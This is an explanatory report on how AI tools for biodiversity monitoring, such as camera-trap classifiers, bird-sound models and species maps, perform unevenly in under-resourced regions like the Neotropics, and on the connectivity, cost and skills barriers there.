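# AI in Biodiversity Conservation and Inequality in Under-Resourced Regions

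## What AI does in conservation and what inequality means here

Conservation AI is the use of machine learning (programs that learn patterns from examples) to monitor, protect or manage wild species and ecosystems. Much of this work happens in species-rich tropical countries with little money, including those of the Neotropics, the tropical Americas from southern Mexico and the Caribbean to South America. In *Inteligencia Artificial para la conservación y uso sostenible de la biodiversidad*, Cañas, Parra-Guevara and colleagues (2025) describe the Neotropics as a region of great biological and cultural diversity, sharp conflicts over land and resources, and severe economic difficulty. Most of them work at the Humboldt Institute, Colombia's national biodiversity research body, and they drew on its projects and debates from 2023 and 2024. They argue that whether an AI tool reinforces existing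 inequalities or opens new opportunities depends on the social and political setting.

### The main uses

The most familiar use of AI in conservation is identifying animals in photographs. A camera trap takes a picture whenever something moves in front of it and can run unattended for a month or more, so it produces pictures faster than biologists can sort them. Software now identifies common species in these pictures as accurately as human experts do, according to *People-Centric AI for Conserving Biodiversity*, a chapter that MIT computer scientist Sara Beery wrote for the United Nations Development Programme in December 2025. In Colombia, the Humboldt Institute and the University of Antioquia built NAIRA, which separates out empty frames, picks out birds and mammals, sorts the mammals into 20 genera, and records the date, temperature, moon phase and coordinates in a standard table.

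In acoustic monitoring, researchers leave recorders in a forest for months and use a model to search the recordings for particular calls. The Humboldt team has trained models to detect a small monkey, *Leontocebus nigricollis*, in the forests of Putumayo, and others to detect frogs or to mark rain so that analysts can remove it. Rangers use the same technique to listen for chainsaws.

AI models can map forest loss by labelling each patch of ground in satellite images as forest, pasture, crop or something else. A change of label can trigger a deforestation alert, a notice that someone has probably cleared the forest there. Models can also learn from past clearing to estimate where it will happen next. Reynolds, Beery and colleagues point out in *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation* (2024) that such forecasts can also estimate how much forest would have been lost without a protection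 scheme, which is necessary for judging whether the scheme worked.

Species distribution models estimate how likely a plant or animal species is to occur in places nobody has surveyed, based on the climate and habitat where people have recorded it.

Genetic data can help identify the species in an area and support bioprospecting, the search for commercially valuable compounds in nature. Animals and plants shed DNA into water and soil, and a model can match the fragments in a sample to a reference database to list the species nearby. In bioprospecting, researchers can start by searching existing databases for promising molecules or species, then shortlist candidates for the laboratory. The Humboldt team is developing such a method for native Colombian species, which it hopes will cost less than the traditional search.

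Finally, conservationists can use chatbots, which answer questions and write text, to summarise research, watch online listings for illegal wildlife trade, or draft environmental impact assessments, the reports that officials consult before they allow a development. Chatbots also fabricate information. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on medical literature reviews in which 28.6% of results from one chatbot and 91.4% from another contained fabricated material. That test dates from 2024 and newer models have replaced both chatbots, so the figures are a poor guide to present error rates. It is still a concern that officials may accept a fluent report without checking it.

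### From a species record to a gain or a loss

All these uses follow the same sequence. People collect data, developers train a model, someone receives the output, a decision follows, and some people end up better or worse off. BioModelos, the Humboldt Institute's platform for species maps, illustrates this sequence.

The data are records of where people have seen or collected a species, and climate and habitat information, much of it from satellites. Modellers feed these into several standard algorithms, which produce a map of the species' probable range. The institute has at least 8,700 such maps in a web service intended to help Colombian agencies choose conservation measures. For birds, it also modelled how habitat changed between 2000 and 2021. Some habitat maps were wrong at the edges of a species' range, so the institute asked experts to pick the best model for each species. It put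 online the maps that passed both the experts' review and a 70% reliability threshold.

Some people and places can gain an advantage at any of these points. If no biologist has visited a valley, there are no records from it and the map of it will be poor. Experts on the review panel can correct a mistake, but a farmer who knows the animal well probably cannot. An agency with a mapping department can use the web service the day it opens. If the agency then restricts land use in one valley because the map shows a threatened bird there, tour guides in the nearest town may earn more, and a family that grazed cattle on the slope may lose its pasture. Cañas and colleagues do not report which decisions the maps changed, or who gained and lost by them, and their paper is typical in this respect. Beery observes that pilot projects can show that a technique works, but that few of them systematically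 assess whether it improves conservation outcomes. There is plenty of evidence about the early steps but little about the last one, where people feel the inequality.

### Equity, and the gaps it applies to

Conservation bodies divide fairness into distribution, procedure and recognition. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN, 2022) defines these terms for protected areas. Distributive equity means that different groups share the costs and benefits fairly. Procedural equity concerns who takes part in making rules and decisions. Recognition equity is respect for people's rights and for their identities, values, knowledge and institutions. *Unpacking Equity* (2016) had already turned this division into a framework of 16 principles, developed in expert workshops and then validated at three sites in East Africa. *Equity, justice and ecosystem services*, from the environment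 and development research institute IIED, notes that recognition long received the least attention of the three.

The distinction matters because a project can do well on one count and badly on another. A conservation group might pay villagers a decent wage to service camera traps but give them no say in where the cameras go. Or it might invite them to every meeting, then produce a map that omits sacred sites and fallow fields because the software has no label for them.

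Judging fairness also means comparing groups, and the widest gap is between countries. In Asia and the Pacific, Beery finds active AI research and strong digital infrastructure in Australia, China, Japan and Singapore, while remote island nations tend to rely on foreign universities and charities whose models may not suit them. There is also a gap between institutions within a country. Cañas and colleagues use "internal colonialism" to describe hierarchies among researchers in the Global South, for instance when those who gather and clean the data get no credit.

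There is also a gap between the state and Indigenous Peoples and local communities, the term international biodiversity agreements use for those who live on and manage biodiverse land. Beery describes them as the main stewards of many species-rich landscapes, but says they often have little part in designing the technology used there. There are inequalities within communities too. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Enhancing nature's contributions to people* points out that women, the elderly and people on low incomes often lack visibility in both data and decisions. Access to digital applications varies with gender, age and income, so a monitoring scheme that pays smartphone owners could easily exclude the people who know the forest best.

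Narrowing one of these gaps can widen another. A national institute that trains its own model becomes less dependent on foreign laboratories, but it may also pull further ahead of a provincial museum that has specimens and no programmers.

### Compared with what?

A tool can help everyone who uses it and still widen the gap between them. In a hypothetical case, a rich agency surveys 100 sites a year and a poor one surveys 10, and both receive the same free software for sorting pictures. The rich agency has spare cameras and staff, so it expands to 500 sites, while the poor one expands to 30. The poor agency now surveys three times as many sites as before, but the difference between the two has grown from 90 sites to 470, and the ratio from 10 to 1 to almost 17 to 1. If the poor agency had reached 60 sites instead, the ratio would have fallen to about 8 to 1 while the difference still grew,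 to 440, so whether inequality rose would depend on the measure used.

Real cities start from positions about as unequal. Beery compares Singapore, where roughly 80% of biodiversity monitoring sites have automated systems and continuous data go back 60 years, with Jakarta, which has one-eighth as many staff for the area it monitors and relies mainly on manual counts and basic camera traps. Better software therefore has far more data to work with in Singapore. The comparison does not measure how AI changed the gap between the two cities, but it shows why a before-and-after study of Jakarta alone could not measure it either.

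The value of an AI project also depends on what else the money could have bought. A sensor network may look clearly better than no project, but less clearly better than spending the same sum on land titles or rangers' wages. Beery warns that technology can divert funds from community organising, legal reform and ecological restoration, and so treat symptoms while leaving insecure land tenure and weak governance unchanged.

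### Two expectations

Hopes that AI will help under-resourced regions start with its potential to lower costs. Field surveys are slow and expensive, and often impossible in remote regions, so an underfunded agency may not know what lives in its forests. Sensors with automatic analysis let a small team cover more ground, day and night. Open models, which anyone may use and adapt, reduce costs further, and Cañas and colleagues expect them to "democratize" access to scientific tools. Hardware is also getting cheaper. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues highlight TinyML, small models that run on low-cost, low-power chips without an internet connection. They note that such a device may lack the storage to keep its raw recordings, which would prevent anyone from checking its results later. The benefits also extend beyond governments.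 The Stockholm Resilience Centre gives the example of Indigenous groups in the Brazilian Amazon that have used drones and AI-based monitoring to defend their territory against illegal miners.

The pessimistic expectation rests on who builds the tools and what data they use. Training data lean towards the Global North and charismatic species, so models may perform worst in the places that most need them. A country without its own engineers depends on outsiders for repairs and updates, and a project may collapse when the donor leaves. Outsiders also bring their own priorities. In Beery's example, a partner with an interest in carbon offsets supplies software that estimates carbon, and local aims for biodiversity or land use are neglected. Reynolds and colleagues use the term "AI colonialism" for a pattern in which data leave the Global South to train models in the North, and instructions on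 how to manage land come back. A precedent is helicopter research, in which foreign scientists collect data in a poorer country and analyse them at home without local partners. Cañas and colleagues say the practice continues and could carry over into AI.

The hope and the worry about AI in conservation conflict less than they seem to. The hope is mainly that poor institutions will be able to do things they could not do before, while the worry is about who gains an advantage and who makes the decisions. Both can be justified for the same project, and Beery and the Humboldt team each take both seriously. The actual disagreement is over facts that vary by place, such as whether the model recognises local species, whether anyone can keep it running, and whether its users can change its purpose.

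Expert opinion on these points comes largely from horizon scans, in which a panel tries to spot developments before they become important. All three recent scans used a version of the Delphi method, where panellists score a long list of ideas privately, discuss the highest-ranked ones, then score again. This limits the influence of senior or talkative members.

| Scan | Panel | Ideas submitted | Ideas chosen |
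|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds and colleagues, AI in conservation | 27 experts: 18 conservation scientists, 9 computer scientists and AI specialists | 104 | 21 |
| Sutherland and colleagues, global conservation | 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers | 96 | 15 |
| Seymour and colleagues, South Africa | 14 biodiversity professionals | 51 | 10 |

The results are informed guesses about the future, and the design of each scan shapes them. Reynolds and colleagues asked how AI could help conservation, so all 21 ideas they chose are potential benefits, and the harms come from a separate discussion. Beery sat on that panel, so the scan and the chapter are not independent. The other two scans favored novelty in their scoring, so a well-known problem, such as the unequal funding of research, would score badly however important it was.

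Who was consulted is a further difficulty. Sutherland and colleagues consulted about 700 people, but report only that more than 10% came from outside Europe, the USA, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. Reynolds and colleagues defend the method by citing a 2009 scan in which panellists' fields of research did not correlate significantly with the issues they chose. This gives some reassurance that specialists do not just favour their own subject, but it doesn't show whether a panel from poorer countries would have chosen differently.

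The South African scan offers a partial test, and its results are less dramatic than the news coverage suggested. Two of its ten issues concern AI, one about monitoring in the field and the other about analysis without experts. Seymour and colleagues stress misidentified species, training data that leave out rare species, and the loss of field experience needed to catch mistakes. They do not focus on inequality. Members of the group emphasised it in June 2026 in Stuff, a South African technology magazine, where they wrote that chatbots favour the research and perspectives of northern institutions, and that using them as a shortcut in African conservation would reinforce colonial systems. This argument may well be right, but it is not among the scan's published results. Seymour and colleagues recommend that future panels include Indigenous and local knowledge holders and people from farming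 and industry.

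## Species recognition where training data are thin

The South African panel worried that training data leave out rare species. Researchers can measure the effect by running a model on recordings or pictures that experts have already labelled and counting what it misses. In tests from 2025 and 2026, bird-sound models missed more species in Central and South America than in the United States or Europe, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the site and the measure.

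### How a model learns a species

A model built in Colombia followed the usual steps. Cortés-Parra, Hortúa and Ríos-Orjuela (2026), in *The evolutionary structure of acoustic learnability*, took recordings of 667 bird species of northern South America from Xeno-canto, a website where volunteers share bird sounds. They cut the recordings into five-second clips and turned each one into a spectrogram, a picture of how the pitch and loudness of a sound change over time. A neural network scored each spectrogram for each of the 667 species. The training program compared the scores with the correct name, adjusted the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times with other clips.

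The team kept about 15% of the clips for a final test. They never split clips from the same recording between the training and test data, because a model might otherwise succeed by recognising background noise from training. The best network identified 94.5% of the test clips correctly.

The same procedure explains why models fail. A model can only assign a name on its list. In the Colombian design, the scores for the 667 species always add up to 100%, so the model labels a bird outside the list as one of them unless the user discards low-scoring answers. It may also misidentify a listed species that has few training examples. If all the recordings of an antbird come from one ravine, for example, the model may associate the species with the sound of the stream there.

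A model can miss even a well-recorded species when it is used in conditions unlike those it was trained on. This loss of accuracy is called domain shift. *MetaPerch* (Chasmai, Dumoulin and Hamer, 2026) describes how it arises with sound. Volunteers tend to record one bird at a time, often a popular species and often near towns. A recorder left in a rainforest picks up many animals at once, plus background noise, and the rare species are often the ones that matter most. Similarly, Beery notes that models trained on North American camera-trap photographs often fail in Asia, where the light, vegetation and species differ.

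### Where the records come from

The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) pools records from museums and from sighting platforms such as eBird (for birds) and iNaturalist (for all wildlife). *Sampling biases shape our view of the natural world* (Hughes et al., 2021) found that open databases of this kind covered less than 7% of the globe, with especially poor coverage of the tropics. In most groups of organisms, more than half the records belonged to fewer than 2% of species.

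Beery traces the skew in biodiversity data to colonial-era collecting and unequal research funding, which favoured species that were easy to reach or worth money. Volunteers add to the skew by recording species where they live and travel. Chapman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Biodiversity monitoring for a just planetary future* that policies and investments based on such data can entrench the inequities that produced the gaps.

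Sound archives are also uneven across animal groups. Google DeepMind trained its Perch 2.0 model on 1.54 million recordings, of which 89% are of birds and 1% of mammals (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, *Perch 2.0*, 2025). Some gaps are deliberate. Xeno-canto has withdrawn recordings of some species because poachers might use them.

The shortage is worse for recordings in which an expert has marked each call, and developers need these recordings to test a model in realistic conditions. *A strongly annotated passive acoustic dataset for tropical bird monitoring* (Ruiz, Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) lists three earlier collections that cover Colombia or its neighbours: 34 hours from coffee farms in Colombia and Costa Rica, 21 hours from the Peruvian Amazon, and 6.7 hours from elsewhere in Colombia. The paper's own dataset, PteroSet, produced jointly by the Humboldt Institute, Microsoft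 and others, adds almost 74 hours, more than doubling the total.

The dataset was slow to make. Four specialists marked 15,372 bird sounds, leaving out faint or ambiguous ones, and still identified the species for fewer than half. The recordings exist because Colombian rules require environmental monitoring around oil and gas projects, so forests without such projects may have no similar recordings.

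### Bird-sound models in the Neotropics and elsewhere

The widest test so far is of BirdNET, a free program that recognises more than 6,000 bird species. *A global assessment of BirdNET performance* (Funosas, Sebastián-González and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2.4 on 4,224 one-minute recordings from 67 sites. Local experts had marked every bird call they could identify in the recordings. The study measured recall, the share of true occurrences that a model detects, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct.

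| Region | Species marked by experts | Species BirdNET found | Recall for single calls | Precision for single calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central and South America | 482 | 56% | 46% | 71% |
| North America, including Mexico | 164 | 76% | 52% | 65% |
| Europe | 182 | 82% | 51% | 61% |
| Asia | 106 | 58% | 26% | 68% |
| Africa | 169 | 49% | 24% | 57% |

BirdNET's detections in Central and South America were correct at least as often as those in Europe. Similarly, an earlier paper, *Large-scale avian vocalization detection delivers reliable global biodiversity insights* (2024), found precision above 90% for 109 of 136 species in Norway, Taiwan, Costa Rica and Brazil, after the researchers set a separate cut-off for each species. BirdNET's weakness in the Neotropics is that it misses birds that are present.

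Part of the gap in species found may come from the design of the test. A species counted as found after one correct detection, and the European recordings contained about 164 marked calls per species, against 57 in Central and South America, so BirdNET had almost three times as many chances to find each European species. The number of calls does not explain the North American result, however, because BirdNET found 76% of species there with only 53 calls per species. The regional difference in detecting single calls is small, and the confidence intervals overlap. Most of the South American data came from a few countries, mainly Brazil and Colombia.

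BirdNET rarely missed a bird because its list lacked the species. The list lacked only 7 of the 482 Central and South American species in the test, but 16% of the African species and 28% of those from Oceania. A newer app, BirdNET Live, recognises 8,927 of the world's roughly 11,000 bird species, according to the University of Würzburg's *Identify birds offline using AI*. The longer list should help most in Africa and Oceania, and less in the Neotropics, where BirdNET already covered nearly all the species tested. A professor at the University of Würzburg plans to use the app in Ecuador's lowland rainforest, which will be a harder test than a German forest.

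Perch's performance varies widely across the Neotropics. Van Merriënboer and colleagues measured how reliably it ranks clips containing a species above clips without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Perch 2.0 scored 0.973 on recordings from the north-eastern United States and 0.953 on those from the Colombian and Costa Rican coffee farms, but only 0.786 on those from lowland rainforest in the Peruvian Amazon.

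The Amazon gap is slowly closing. The original Perch scored 0.21 lower in Peru than in the north-eastern United States, Perch 2.0 scored 0.19 lower, and MetaPerch scored 0.17 lower. Chasmai and colleagues built MetaPerch by training a similar model to predict the place and season of a recording as well as the species, using information that volunteers had already supplied. All three comparisons depend on the same 21 hours of Peruvian recordings, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the Amazon.

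Recording quality seems to matter at least as much as geography. On clear Xeno-canto recordings of northern South American birds, BirdNET named 90.3% correctly and the Colombian model 95.7%, though Cortés-Parra and colleagues caution that BirdNET may have trained on some of those recordings. In field recordings from the wider region, BirdNET found only 46% of calls. The two measures differ, but a buyer who saw only the 90.3% figure would expect far too much of BirdNET in a forest.

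Domain shift also occurs within one country. Ruiz and colleagues recorded in Putumayo, at the edge of the Amazon, and in Magdalena, in the Caribbean lowlands. They list differences between recording sites among the main difficulties their dataset poses for a model. A national dataset drawn from one region may therefore work poorly for another.

### Camera-trap models

Camera-trap software usually works in two stages. A detector such as MegaDetector finds an animal and draws a box around it. A classifier, such as Google's SpeciesNet or a regional model, then identifies it. Detection requires less local knowledge than identification, so the detector works better in new regions than the classifier does.

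*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a test of DeepFaune-SSA, a classifier for African species, on 27,678 images from sources outside its training data. Used together, MegaDetector and the classifier detected the animal in 98.4% of the images and identified the species correctly in 90.1%. Accuracy was similar in desert, savanna and woodland. Two versions of a British counterpart scored 88.8% and 90.6% on their own tests, so a model with enough regional data can do about as well in Africa as in Britain.

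A model's average accuracy can hide complete failures for some species. *Reevaluating Automated Wildlife Species Detection* (2025) tested a ready-made image model on 90 species and found an overall accuracy of 62%. The model was at least 90% accurate for 48 of them but never recognised 26 others. A park needs to know which group its own animals fall into.

### From missed calls to a false absence

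A false absence is a record that a species is missing from a site where it lives. If a model has recall r for each recording in which the species calls, and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses the species in all n such recordings is (1 − r)^n.

In an invented example, an agency has five recordings of a rare antbird. If recall r is 0.6, the chance of missing the bird in all five is 0.4^5, or about 1%. If r is 0.2, the chance is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Cutting recall to a third therefore makes a false absence 32 times as likely. To bring the risk back down to about 1%, the agency would need 21 recordings, about four times as much fieldwork, because its birds were poorly represented in someone else's training data.

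BirdNET can miss most of a species' calls. In a Chinese study, *Patterns of Vocal Activity of the Chinese Bamboo Partridge Using BirdNET Analyzer*, it found 16.6% of the partridge's calls, while a simpler model that the researchers trained on local recordings found 75.2%.

The calculation underestimates the risk when errors share a cause. In another invented example, antbirds in half of the agency's forests sing a dialect the model was trained on, and its recall there is 0.8. Those in the other half sing a dialect missing from its training data, and its recall there is 0. Average recall is 0.4, so the formula gives about an 8% risk of missing the species in five recordings. The true risk for a forest picked at random is 50%, and it would still be 50% after fifty recordings, because every recording fails in the forests with the unfamiliar dialect. For a species that isn't on the model's list,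 the risk is 100% however long the recorders run.

More recording does help where the model has been trained on the local birds. *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* (Fairbairn, Burmeister et al., 2025) compared BirdNET with two experts on 930 minutes of sound from a rooftop in Munich. With near-default settings, BirdNET found 69% of the species calling in a given minute, 88% in a given day, 96% in a given week, and all 23 over the whole period.

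Even there, errors may have clustered. On average, a species that called on a given day did so in about five of the 31 recorded minutes. With five independent 69% chances to detect each species, BirdNET would have missed less than 1% of them, but it missed 12%. Some of the missed species probably called in only one recorded minute, so the comparison does not prove clustering. A further drawback is that BirdNET's full list included 70 species that the experts had not found.

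Occupancy models can partly correct for missed detections by using repeated surveys to estimate how often observers overlook a species that is present. They work well when a species is detected in some recordings but not in others. They cannot estimate this rate if the software never reports the species anywhere.

### When someone acts on a false absence

BirdNET can limit its identifications of bird calls to species that eBird users have reported near a site at that time of year. This prevents some absurd identifications, but it also excluded 6% of the species that experts had heard in Central and South America, 6% in Europe, 1% in North America and 10% in Asia. BirdNET never reported one Asian warbler, *Abroscopus albogularis*, although it was common in the test recordings. Funosas and colleagues expect wrongful exclusions to be a particular problem in places with few eBird records, and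 advise users to check the species lists by hand.

Software can also record a missed animal as absent. Cañas and colleagues explain that NAIRA III, the Colombian camera-trap program, automatically compiles tables of presence and absence from its identifications, which saves biologists a tedious job. But a reader of the table cannot tell whether a zero means that no animal passed the camera or that the program failed to recognise one that did.

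In Colombia, acoustic surveys are already part of the monitoring that oil and gas projects must carry out. If software missed a threatened frog in a concession, the regulator could approve drilling without any condition to protect it. None of the accuracy studies described here traces a missed species through to a regulator's decision, and human specialists labelled the PteroSet recordings.

Uneven detection could distort funding in a similar way. A donor might rank forests by the number of threatened bird species that BirdNET detects. If a North American forest and a South American forest each had 20 such species, BirdNET would detect 15 in the first and 11 in the second, at the rates in the table above. Beery argues that weak models in data-poor regions reinforce "cycles of invisibility and underinvestment". This is plausible, but these studies don't measure how much funding is affected.

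Funosas and colleagues say that in biodiversity research, reporting an absent species is usually worse than missing a present one, because false reports inflate the species count and occupancy models can allow for misses. That is reasonable for a scientist comparing forests, but for a regulator deciding whether to allow a mine, a miss is worse because the species may be gone before anyone looks again. If an untested model doesn't detect a species, the safest rule for the regulator is to treat its presence as unknown and send someone to check, which a rich agency can afford to do more often than a poor one.

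### Remedies and the data they need

The easiest remedy is to change a setting. BirdNET analyses sound in three-second windows and may fail to recognise a call that falls across two of them. *Optimization of passive acoustic bird surveys*, which used the same 4,224 recordings, found that overlapping the windows by two seconds consistently improved detection of both calls and species, and recommends doing so. This requires no new training data, but the computer has to process about three times as many windows, and the model still cannot recognise species it was not trained on.

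Transfer learning lets a developer adapt a model trained on a large dataset to a new task with far fewer examples. A large sound model has already learned to turn a sound into a list of numbers that captures its main features, so the developer only has to train a small final step that links those numbers to local names. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) reports adapting BirdNET with 1,216 labelled calls in 24 classes, with 34 to 100 calls per class. The adapted model's average F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.75, compared with 0.56 for a conventional method that used hand-designed sound features. The training did not need a graphics processor. However, recall for one class was only 0.32, which means the model identified about a third of that class's calls.

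The gain can be even larger. Van Merriënboer and colleagues applied Google's whale model directly to recordings of humpbacks and orcas that it had not been trained on, and it scored 0.612 on their 0.5-to-1 scale. When they kept its learned features and retrained only the last step, with 16 examples per class, it scored 0.954. Perch 2.0, which had almost no marine sound in its training data, scored 0.989 on the same task.

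A small institute can collect sixteen recordings per species for many animals, but it may not be able to get that many for the rarest, which are often the species a conservation agency most needs to find.

Experts can also correct the model's uncertain answers. This saves time only if the model is reliably less confident when it is wrong, and regional training seems to help with that. The Colombian model's median confidence was 0.32 when it was wrong and 0.96 when it was right. BirdNET's figures on the same recordings were 0.63 and 0.99, so its mistakes were harder to pick out. *Optimizing BirdNET*, a post on the British Ornithologists' Union blog, calls expert checking essential because accuracy varies so much between species and regions.

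However, checking detections does not reveal species that the software missed. In Munich, Fairbairn and colleagues reviewed up to 50 detections per species and confirmed that BirdNET had found a song thrush that both experts had missed. The review could not recover the five species that BirdNET had missed at the stricter settings, because there were no detections to listen to. To find false absences, an expert has to search recordings in which the software reported nothing, which takes much longer.

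Regional bias tests show where that effort is most needed, and they require labelled recordings but no new training. The collection behind the global BirdNET test is open to anyone and contains over 90,000 annotated bird songs from 72 locations, according to *AI listens to birds* (2026), an article from CTFC, the Catalan forest research centre that led the work. An agency can check how BirdNET performed on a given species before relying on it. The test does not improve the model, and its coverage has the familiar gaps, with fewer than ten sites each in Africa, Asia and Oceania.

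Building a regional model requires the most data and can bring the largest gains. *DeepForestVisionV2* (Magaldi, 2026) describes a camera-trap model for African tropical forests, trained on 1.5 million photographs and 243,000 videos from several countries. The earlier version recognized animals of the forest floor but performed poorly on livestock, birds and tree-dwelling monkeys. On videos from the edge of a park in Uganda, the new version raised accuracy from 62% to 86% and cut false alarms from 11 to none. Much of the improvement came from adding categories that local users needed, which a distant developer might have overlooked.

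Beery cites HawkEars, a Canadian bird-sound model, as an example of what a carefully curated regional dataset can achieve. Its developers gathered recordings of 317 Canadian bird species, and the model is now in use across Canada's national parks. Beery recommends that several countries in Asia and the Pacific work together on a similar effort. The task would be much bigger in the Neotropics. Colombia alone has about 1,900 bird species, six times as many as the HawkEars dataset covers, and less money to spend on each.

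NAIRA III simplifies the task by identifying animals only to genus, the rank above species, which gives each category more examples. But one genus can contain both common and threatened animals. *Leopardus*, for instance, includes the widespread ocelot and the much rarer oncilla, which a biologist still has to tell apart. For an agency with thousands of unsorted pictures, this may be a sensible trade-off, since it leaves only the difficult judgements to the biologist.

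### Chatbots and written expertise

Chatbots learn from text, and conservation writing also has geographic gaps. In *AI chatbots contribute to global conservation injustices*, Urzedo and colleagues (2024) repeatedly questioned ChatGPT about ecological restoration and analysed whose expertise its answers drew on. More than two-thirds of the answers relied on male academics at US universities. Evidence from low- and lower-middle-income countries accounted for 7%, and the restoration experience of Indigenous Peoples and communities for 2%.

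This supports the complaint by members of the South African panel that chatbots favour northern institutions. It is harder to tell how much of the imbalance ChatGPT added. It would be repeating an existing skew if 7% of published restoration research came from poorer countries, but worsening it if the share were 20%. The study tested a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced, so its percentages do not describe current models. Many current models can search the web, which could bring in local reports or only the most-cited American papers. Asking them the same questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese would help show which happens.

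## Internet, equipment, skills and running costs

An organisation can download BirdNET for free and upload camera-trap pictures to Wildlife Insights, a free AI service that sorts them. It still has to put sensors in the forest, keep them powered, and get the recordings to a computer that can process them. It also needs people who can check the results, someone to repair what breaks, and instructions in a language its field staff can read. According to IIED's *Can AI support locally-led nature restoration?* (2026), many community-level organisations lack even laptops, smartphones or reliable internet, which makes it unrealistic for them to adopt AI.

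### Internet coverage in the Amazon

*Advancing Amazon Conservation Through Digital Technologies* (Comini, 2026), written for the World Bank, estimates how much of the Amazon had broadband in 2024. The estimate uses scans of 4G and 5G mobile signals and speed tests that people ran on fixed lines, both from Ookla, the company behind the Speedtest app. It covers about 33 million people in seven countries and French Guiana, but excludes Venezuela.

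| | Share of land covered | Share of people covered |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Amazon biome | 3.5% | 85% |
| Indigenous territories | 0.93% | 63% |

Networks follow the main rivers, roads and towns, so they reach most people but almost none of the forest. A camera placed at random in the biome would have about a 1 in 29 chance of being within coverage, or about 1 in 108 in an Indigenous territory. The proportion of people in Indigenous territories who have coverage also varies widely by country, and is lowest in Guyana (17%), Colombia (36%) and Brazil (38%).

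These numbers are approximate. Comini warns that the fixed-line figures may be too low because they depend on speed tests. The World Bank's *Harnessing digital innovation to safeguard the Amazon*, a blog post that Comini co-wrote in July 2026, gives 0.69% for the land covered in Indigenous territories, so both estimates are under 1%.

Camera traps can record without internet, so monitoring is possible where coverage is poor. But someone has to fetch the memory cards, and a picture may be months old before anyone sees it.

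The analysis left out satellite internet because satellites can technically reach the whole region, and counting them would have raised coverage to 100% and hidden the differences between places. The 3.5% figure therefore understates the share of the forest where a connection is possible, since a village with a dish, a power supply and money for the subscription can get online almost anywhere.

Even where there is coverage, a household may not use the internet because nobody there can afford a phone or charge one. In Colombia's Amazonas department, 29% of households use the internet, compared with 64% nationally. In Peru's Amazonas department, 59.5% of people use it, compared with 77% nationally. The share is much higher in Brazil's Legal Amazon, an administrative region that includes large cities, where 87.5% of people over the age of ten use the internet.

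Comini estimates that it would cost $6–7 billion to build and run networks that gave everyone in the biome at least 10 megabits per second at peak hours. Supplying electricity to off-grid mobile towers would add $500–800 million. About 4.8 million people lack coverage, so the main estimate is roughly $1,200 to $1,450 for each of them. Fibre-optic cable accounts for about 60% of the cost, and Brazil alone needs about $4 billion.

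No conservation agency could pay for this. The Humboldt Institute's entire 2024 budget was about $34 million, less than 1% of the lower estimate. The decision therefore rests with telecommunications ministries and companies, which have little commercial reason to serve scattered, poor communities. The plan would also leave most of the forest, where many of the sensors are, without a signal, because it is designed to connect people.

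### Money, skills and language

Comini's team also asked 40 organisations working in the Amazon what barriers they had met in using digital technology. The organisations included government agencies, charities, research bodies and Indigenous organisations. The consultations involved about 100 people and took place between April 2024 and May 2025.

| Barrier | Share of organisations naming it |
|---|---|
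| Money and other resources | 92% |
| Infrastructure and logistics | 70% |
| Skills and training | 68% |
| Weak governance and fragmented institutions | 62% |
| Access to technology and ease of use | 24% |
| Social and cultural barriers | 22% |

Import tariffs make devices more expensive, slow procurement delays their arrival, and cloud storage costs money even when the software is free. At the Humboldt Institute, sensors and satellites produce more data than local systems can process and store.

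The low figures at the bottom of the table may understate the problems they measure. Only six of the 40 organisations consulted were classed as representing Indigenous Peoples and local communities, who are the most likely to face language barriers or to distrust outsiders' technology. Nearly all of the 40 were established organisations that already used or supplied these tools, so a village association that had never been able to afford a sensor would not have been included.

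Skills are hard to build, and projects lose them when trained people leave. CPI-Acre, an organisation that supports Indigenous groups in the Brazilian state of Acre, has trained more than 360 Indigenous monitors, 19% of them women, and has run over 50 technical workshops since 2017. In neighbouring Rondônia, a scheme led by the Kanindé association has trained 90 monitors, but many leave and the training has to start again. Brazil also has a shortage of environmental agents, with roughly one for every thousand square kilometres of preserved land.

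Good design can reduce the training needed. In Rondônia, Indigenous monitors helped develop icons for SMART, a free app for recording patrols, so that people could use it with less reading and writing. The icons help elders who are less familiar with Portuguese to use the app, but not to interpret the data, which is often the scarcer skill.

In *Innovate 4 Nature*, a UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology study, Lawson and Braunholtz (2026) found that training in low- and middle-income countries concentrates on collecting data, while the analysis often happens in a capital city or abroad. Of the 56 people interviewed in Kenya, 35 reported a shortage of local technical skills and 30 named power and network problems as major barriers. Participants wanted "frugal" technology that is durable, repairable locally and usable with little training. When devices or platforms changed frequently, rangers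 and communities had to learn everything again.

### Who can afford the technology

The best-known global evidence comes from *A global community-sourced assessment of the state of conservation technology* (Speaker, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2022). It reports a 2020 survey of 248 users and developers, reached through the contacts of WILDLABS, an online network for people who work with conservation technology. The paper compares answers from developed and developing economies using odds ratios. An odds ratio is one group's odds of an event divided by another's, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not.

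Respondents in developing economies had higher odds than those in rich countries of reporting upfront cost (odds ratio 2.78) and maintenance cost (4.23) as major constraints. These odds ratios are larger than the corresponding ratios of percentages. If 40% of respondents in rich countries named upfront cost, an odds ratio of 2.78 would imply 65% in poorer ones, about 1.6 times the share. The evidence is stronger for maintenance cost, which easily passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, while upfront cost only just passed it. Speaker and colleagues tested around 30 combinations of constraint and personal characteristic, so one or two would probably have passed by chance.

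The latest survey results are in WILDLABS's *The State of Conservation Technology 2023* (2023), which pools 671 responses from 2020 to 2022. WILDLABS issued another version in September 2025, but it uses the same data and so describes conditions from at least four years ago.

| Barrier for users in developing economies | How much more likely they were to report it |
|---|---|
| Lack of local suppliers and support | 5 times |
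| Maintenance costs | 3 times |
| Upfront costs | 2.5 times |
| Access to training and mentoring | 2.5 times |

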